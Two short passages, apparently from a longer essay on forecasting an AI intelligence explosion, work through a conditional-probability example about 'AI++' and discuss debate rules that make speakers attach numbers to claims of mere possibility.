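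One observation can bear on both questions without being counted twice. In the earlier notation, Q is the claim that AI++ is physically possible and X is an explosion that reaches AI++ by an agreed date, so P(X) = P(Q) × P(X | Q). If the laboratory's demonstration raises P(Q) from 0.8 to 0.9 and P(X | Q) from 0.1 to 0.3, then P(X) rises from 0.08 to 0.27. This is not double counting, because P(X | Q) is estimated on the assumption that AI++ is possible, and its increase reflects only what else the demonstration shows.

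This version fully fixes the first fault but only partly fixes the second. Debate rules can require anyone who says "possible" or "merely possible" to give a probability, even a range as wide as 1% to 60%. People who refuse to give numbers could instead say what evidence would change their minds, as Yudkowsky asked. But a speaker who benefits from the ambiguity has little reason to accept such rules, and usually nobody enforces them outside a moderated debate or an edited volume.
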